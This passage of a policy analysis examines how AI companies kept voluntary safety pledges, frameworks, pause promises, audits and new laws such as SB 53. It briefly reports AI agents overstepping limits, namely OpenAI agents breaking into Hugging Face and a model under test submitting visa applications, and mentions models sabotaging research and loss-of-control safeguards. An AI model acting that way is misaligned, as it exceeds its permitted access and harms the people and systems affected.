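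- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Few of these promises are specific enough to break. For instance, the companies committed to "protecting children" without saying how. Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. A company slightly behind the leader could therefore release a new model without red-teaming it and still meet its commitments. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

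The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). By February 2025, 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia had also joined, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

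Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy for testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities and responding to any it finds. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Companies could change their approach, but they had to explain why publicly.

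Neither set of commitments created a body to check on the companies or a penalty for breaking a promise. Under the Seoul text, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether it is following its framework, but it doesn't have to involve them.

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the promised access by late April 2024.

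### How the White House signatories scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. As evidence, they counted only what the 16 signatories had themselves publicly disclosed by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

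Companies scored 52 percent on average, according to the published abstract. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest with 13. Average scores varied more across commitments than across companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
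| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The top score is misleading, because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for marking them. Without that commitment's four indicators, the overall average falls to about

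(52 × 30 − 92 × 4) ÷ 26 ≈ 46 percent.

The lowest score, 17 percent for model weight security, is also uncertain. The paper's detailed results put it at 23 percent. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks in the detailed results and zero in the lower figure.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did. They have good reason to keep some security measures secret, since a detailed description could help a thief. The score for securing model weights is therefore weak evidence that companies left the weights unprotected. The low score for rewarding people who report flaws is harder to excuse, because such rewards work only if people know about them.

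The scoring could also be generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

Even a complete record of what the companies did wouldn't show whether the pledge changed their behavior. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but a company selling a model has a reason to advertise what it can do with or without a pledge. The seven companies that signed first scored 69 percent on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would make the gap a selection effect. To estimate the pledge's effect, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed.

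OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. This was clearly a new change, since the institute didn't exist when they made their pledge. But of the 16 companies that had promised to share information with the government, only these two got credit for doing so.

### Who published a safety framework?

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check, because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether a document exists. The table uses the lists in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

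| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Framework after the summit, by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI (at first a draft) |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
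| No framework by late 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The Seoul pledge can't have caused the three earliest frameworks, which also came from three of the most advanced developers. It probably prompted several of the other nine. Meta, for example, published its first framework a week before the deadline. This is some of the best evidence that an AI pledge changed what companies did, but the change was that they published policies, which doesn't by itself make their conduct safer.

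Publishing a document also didn't mean a company had kept the whole promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the frameworks soon after the deadline and found that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not kept all of it, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

Some frameworks left out a promise to stop deploying or developing a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) found that nine of the 12 frameworks gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six had both, and Cohere's had neither.

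### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded all 12 against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, covering how a company finds risks, how it measures them, how it reduces them and who is in charge. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, giving a firm promise ("we will") a higher score than a vague one ("we may consider").

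Anthropic scored 34 percent, followed by OpenAI (33), G42 (24), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), xAI and Nvidia (16 each), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8). The median was 18 percent.

The standard is very demanding. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best score any company achieved on each criterion would still score only 54 percent overall. For measuring risk, this combined score was 39 percent, perhaps because nobody has developed good methods. For management practices, however, the combined score was 75 percent, while the median was 20 percent. Other industries have used risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could adopt them now.

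Several of the gaps also appeared in older schemes. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so companies could keep bad findings secret, as happened with factory audits. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Responsible Care certification also examined management systems instead of emissions, and it had no detectable average effect on pollution.

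The frameworks were weakest on the risk that people lose control of an AI system, where the median score for safeguards was 6 percent. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. That may accurately reflect the state of the science, but outsiders can't tell from it whether a company is ready for the danger.

These grades measure what companies wrote, so a careful company could score worse than a careless one that wrote more. That helps explain why Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, while broader assessments put Google DeepMind ahead. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

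xAI's conduct clearly differed from its policy. The company had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, where such results normally appear. Its draft framework had set specific limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, dropped those limits. It also changed several actions from things xAI "would" do to things it "may" do.

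California can now fine AI companies up to $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks. This encourages them to keep their promises, but also to make those promises vaguer.

### How four companies weakened their promises to pause

A promise to pause is the part of a framework most likely to cost a company money, because the company has to stop if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability before adequate safeguards are ready, whatever its competitors do. The promise matters most when stopping is expensive, but the company then also has the most reason to change it.

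Anthropic described its original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. By version 2.2, in May 2025, the policy said that Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if other companies lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that the extra risk Anthropic caused would be small. Version 3, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. One expert who reviewed it for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) said that Anthropic now promised only "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors did.

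In a lengthy explanation of the change, Anthropic said it restructured the policy partly because the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* (2026). The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework still bars the company from deploying models that reach a "High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At a higher threshold, called Critical, the framework requires safeguards even during development. But the same expert panel found that the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its internal safety group.

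Version 3 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from September 2025, lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Version 2 had no such provision. Some of the wording also became vaguer. One threshold in version 2 covered AI that sped up AI research "substantially" compared with "2020–2024 rates", and gave a doubling as an example. The threshold now refers to "historical rates" and gives no number. One of the panel's experts concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause.

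As of July 2025, Meta's framework included a pledge that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a similar model from another company could be enough to keep Meta's below the threshold. By July 2026, an expert on the panel judged that Meta had backslid on pausing too.

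These judgments about Google DeepMind and Meta partly depend on what counts as a promise to pause. METR's December 2025 comparison still listed both companies as having conditions for halting deployment and development. The panel may have seen later changes, since it looked at evidence up to June 2026, or it may have thought the conditions too weak to count.

The main argument for the changes, made by the leading developers' trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. If one company pauses and its competitors don't, it falls behind and the world may be little safer. This is a serious argument, but it was just as true when the companies made their promises.

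Measuring risk against competitors also creates a new problem. Suppose each new model may be 5 percent riskier than the riskiest one already on sale. No single release looks reckless, but after ten releases the permitted risk has grown by a factor of

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63,

or 63 percent, without any company breaking its rules.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies may revise their approach if they explain why. Anthropic explained its changes. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording at xAI and Google DeepMind. The lack of one arguably breaks the commitments, even if the changes themselves don't.

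In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But each wanted several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, and none offered to pause before the others did.

### The 2026 AI Safety Index

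The expert panel's judgments come from an index that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. One area, "existential safety," covers companies' plans for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

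| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

About 16 months after the Seoul deadline, Mistral and Z.ai had still published no framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had none either, but they had never signed the commitments.

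Unlike the study of frameworks, the index also looked at what companies did. It found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' safety tests and reported that some developers pay their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. The delay matters because some dangers, such as a model sabotaging the company's research, don't depend on public release.

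The grades reflect the views of people who were already worried about advanced AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several panel members, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share its concerns. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

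Some of the indicators are also questionable measures of safety. Two of them are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, but a company could test its models carefully without doing either. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download and modify their models, because their customers add their own safeguards.

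These objections matter more for the exact grades than for the main findings about frameworks, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts. However, although the panel did its own grading, the index is not fully independent confirmation of SaferAI's study, because SaferAI supplied the indicators and evidence on frameworks.

### Safety decisions that cost something

Companies have sometimes restricted their models at a likely cost to themselves. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and could write programs to exploit them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public. Holding back its best product probably cost Anthropic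 sales, and safety frameworks are supposed to lead to such decisions. But Anthropic might have done the same without a framework, since it could have faced lawsuits or government action if criminals had used Mythos.

Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its limits still allowed many military uses. When reporters asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the model, but that the use didn't violate the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

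Some promises of openness have held up as well. Anthropic keeps a public page listing each of its commitments and what it has done to meet it. In October 2025 and March 2026, METR published outside reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. This is more scrutiny than most signatories accept, though Anthropic chooses whether to invite reviewers and could stop.

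## What does this record predict for the newest AI pledges?

In September 2026 six technology companies signed a safety accord with President Donald Trump, and in December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The older record suggests they will probably meet that deadline, but the audits will change little if each company picks its own auditor and can keep the report private. AI differs from clothing and palm oil in ways that could make this prediction wrong. California and the European Union have also turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties.

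### The White House accord

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities followed a series of security incidents. In the best known, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, signed the commitment. Amazon and Microsoft, which made both the 2023 and 2024 pledges, did not sign.

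Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the accord's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promises to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to make sure these controls work
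- have outsiders assess it
- have an independent committee of its board review reports on the controls.

The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

The dates came on December 3, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31, and to set minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. The wording for the board committee is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" have it meet by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will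 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The deadline for hiring an auditor oddly comes a month before the deadline for settling the standards for the controls, and each company will write those standards itself.

The task force has also told the companies to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's first action to a model that Anthropic was testing, which submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Incident reports could give the government information that the companies would not have volunteered, but outsiders benefit only if someone publishes the reports.

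### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks and published them on December 4. They include "prudence at the frontier", human accountability where the stakes are highest, and AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design". The text also mentions "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

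It isn't clear who has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls several companies signatories, but Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) calls them participants. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that no list of signatories exists.

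| | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Six signatories | Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others |
| Duties | Controls, an internal team, outside assessment, board review | Ten broad principles |
| Auditing | By an external auditor the company hires | None |
| Deadlines | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | None |
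| Disclosure | A timeline for controls; no announced duty to publish audit results | None |
| Penalties | None announced | None |
| Remedy for people harmed | None announced | None, though the text favors a right of appeal to a human |

The right of appeal is the most concrete part of the Dumfries text. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), citing Politico, reports that this right would cover the most consequential decisions in areas such as health, justice and education. But the principles are voluntary, and nobody checks whether companies follow them. Ditchley says it did not intend to prescribe a system of regulation, so it would be unfair to fault the text for lacking one, but whether the text will change anything is still a reasonable question.

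### What to expect if nothing else changes

The six companies will probably meet the December deadlines. All six have published safety frameworks, which several other signatories of the Seoul commitments didn't do, and hiring an auditor costs them very little. This prediction is wrong if any of them has no auditor by the end of January. Meeting the deadlines would be weak evidence that the accord changed their conduct, because some already had internal safety teams and had worked with outside testers.

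The audits themselves are a harder test. In Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their auditors, the auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit for particulates when the true share was 59 percent. They therefore exposed at most

7 ÷ 59 ≈ 12 percent

of the violators. AI auditors may face even stronger pressure to please, because a firm that specializes in auditing the accord's signatories has only six possible clients. A factory auditor who loses one client can look for thousands of others.

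If companies choose their auditors, set the scope and keep the reports, we should expect audits to find mainly procedural faults, companies to publish only favorable summaries, and no audit to delay a launch. This prediction would be wrong if, say by the end of 2027, an auditor hired under the accord published a serious finding in full and the company held back a model until it had fixed the problem.

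A clean report would not prove the prediction right, since the company might be well run. Duflo and colleagues could tell accurate reports from false ones in Gujarat because other engineers measured the same chimneys again. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for a government institute to repeat a sample of the auditor's tests without the company knowing beforehand which ones. If the task force also assigned the auditors and acted on their findings, the Gujarat trial would give reason to expect more honest reports.

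The standards due in January will probably describe what each company already does. Responsible Care's codes were loose enough for members to comply without cutting pollution, and AI companies have loosened their own frameworks. Anyone can check this prediction by comparing the new standards with the frameworks in force in December, if the companies publish them. A standard that forced a company to change how it trains a model would be evidence against the prediction.

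What happens after January depends on the threat of a law. The chocolate companies missed one deadline after another once Congress had dropped the labeling bill. Trump still opposes federal AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that earlier proposals are obsolete and that consensus is "elusive". But Democrats will lead the new Congress, which makes a bill more likely to advance, though not necessarily to become law. If a serious bill moves forward, the companies will probably do more than the accord requires. If none does, they will probably fall behind on the vaguer promises, and perhaps jointly announce new dates. Another incident like the Hugging Face break-in could change this quickly, and it would then be hard to tell whether the companies were responding to the incident or to the threat of a law.

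The Dumfries principles probably won't measurably change what companies build. They resemble the UN Global Compact, whose members improved mostly on superficial measures, but they don't even require a yearly report. Thesis9 suggests that campaigners could later quote the principles to companies. That would have some value, though it works better against a company that has signed a pledge.

### How far the comparison with other industries holds

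Like the companies in the older schemes, AI companies produce most of the evidence about their own conduct, lose customers if they spend time on precautions that competitors skip, and have made promises too vague to break. They also differ in important ways, some of which favor the new pledges.

Monitoring six companies should be far easier than monitoring thousands of factories or farms, and all six are famous enough for bad publicity to hurt them. But in the Amazon, a few traders disciplined many farmers who needed to sell to them, whereas the six AI companies would have to discipline one another. Nvidia comes closest to having the traders' leverage, because the others need its chips and it could refuse to supply a company that ignored the rules. The accord's announced terms include no provision for this, and Nvidia would lose sales by doing it. The US government has similar leverage as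 a large customer, but the Pentagon dropped Anthropic for placing too many limits on its model.

Even if all six behaved well, customers could cause leakage by switching to developers outside the accord, such as DeepSeek or Mistral.

AI also changes faster than any audit cycle in the older schemes. A Responsible Care certificate lasted three years, long enough for an AI company to replace its best model several times. Auditors could avoid this problem by examining how the company makes decisions instead of a particular model, but Responsible Care's certification did something close to that, without detectable results.

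Rare disasters are a problem for evaluation as well as for safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pledge cuts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, which would be an enormous success. The chance of getting through ten years without one would be

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82 percent without the pledge

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 percent with it.

Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the pledge worked would be only about 53 percent sure after ten years without a major incident. Evaluators will have to rely on smaller incidents and near misses, but those counts, like counts of factory violations, can rise just because reporting improves.

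AI also lacks a tool for outside monitoring as good as satellites. Outsiders can test a released model as often as they like, which gives them more access than a labor group has to a locked factory. But they can't see how a company trained the model, how well it guards the weights, or what its staff do with unreleased models, and some of the worst risks arise in these areas.

The most hopeful difference is that AI accidents can hurt the companies that cause them. This risk may also explain why Responsible Care seems to have done more about accidents than about pollution. OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors in its stock market listing prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reports. On this view, the companies should want good controls on their agents even without audits.

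This argument works best for accidents that are likely, costly to the company and traceable to it. It is much weaker for the largest dangers. If six companies contribute equally to a shared risk, one that stops removes at most a sixth of it and bears the whole cost of stopping. The companies' leaders seem to agree, since they have offered to slow down only if their competitors do too. A shared danger gives them a reason to want a binding agreement, but little reason to keep a promise that others may break.

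### Better audits and an industry standards body

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring them. The question is still a good one, because RINA was accredited and handed the Ali Enterprises audit to an unaccredited firm.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, and his co-authors, is the most detailed proposal. It calls for third parties to verify companies' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

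Such access would deal with one of the main failures of factory audits, where inspectors saw only the records that managers chose to show them. Access alone would not make auditors willing to report what they found. The Gujarat reforms would help, but assigning auditors by lottery requires several competent firms. Few people outside the companies know enough to audit a frontier model, and those who do often want to work for the companies later, or already have. Companies would also worry about leaks, since an auditor with deep access could carry secrets from one client to the next.

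Another proposal is a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes rules, inspects members, fines them and can expel them. The law makes it much stronger than ordinary industry self-regulation. Firms that deal with the public generally have to belong, so expulsion can end their business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

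An AI version could update technical rules faster than Congress and pay enough to hire experts. But without a law behind it, it would have the same weakness as RSPO and FSC, since a company could quit when the rules became expensive.

The most obvious objection is capture by the largest developers, which would supply most of the money and expertise. They could write rules that suit their own models and burden smaller competitors or those that let anyone download their models. FINRA's rules require more public members than industry members on its board, which helps the public members win votes but doesn't give them expertise or the courage to oppose the industry. Bernard Madoff had held senior posts at FINRA's predecessor, and his brokerage was a member, but neither organization caught his fraud. FINRA argued that it had no authority over the part of the business where the fraud took place,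 which is much the same defense that auditors gave after Rana Plaza.

Antitrust law limits what the companies can do together. They can agree on how to test for dangerous abilities with little risk, but agreeing to delay new models, or to refuse business to a developer that won't follow the rules, is a joint limit on competition. Brazilian investigators saw the soy moratorium the same way. A president's approval may not protect the companies. In 1940 the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for jointly propping up gasoline prices, and ruled that federal officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave the companies no immunity.

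The accord mostly avoids this problem by making each company responsible for its own technology, but it therefore lacks the joint pressure that made the soy moratorium and the Bangladesh agreements work. Congress could allow narrow cooperation on safety under government supervision, much as it did for stockbrokers. The supervisor would have to make sure the companies weren't using safety as an excuse to keep out competitors.

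### When a promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to do several things they had earlier promised voluntarily. The main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement in them. They generally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

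California's law solves the simplest problem with the Seoul commitments, which was that a company could break its own policy without legal penalty. But the law doesn't set the content of the policy. Lawmakers also removed a requirement for independent audits from an earlier draft, so a company can comply without hiring an auditor.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the law. Signatories must send their frameworks and reports on each model to the EU's AI Office. They must also have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless the model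 is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

The two laws differ greatly in the size of their penalties. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be 0.005 percent of revenue. The EU's maximum for these developers is 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million.

A fine of that size could outweigh the profit from releasing a model a few weeks early. But it can deter companies only if they expect the European Commission to impose it, which the Act did not allow before August 2026.

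Early compliance suggests that the laws do more to make companies produce documents than to settle what those documents require. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the European code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral published no framework after Seoul but has agreed to give one to the AI Office. The legal duty may have had more effect than the pledge, though outsiders can't judge a document that only the regulator has read.

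In February 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked the Seoul frameworks, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The law had taken effect weeks earlier. OpenAI had rated the model's cyberattack abilities as High, and the Midas Project said OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own against people's wishes. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model could also work independently for long periods.

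Whoever is right, a company that writes its own rules can also dispute what they meant. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting minimum terms for the frameworks, as the European code partly does.

Neither law does much for people who are harmed. Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, and the money doesn't go to victims. The people suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in are relying on a California law against computer fraud instead.
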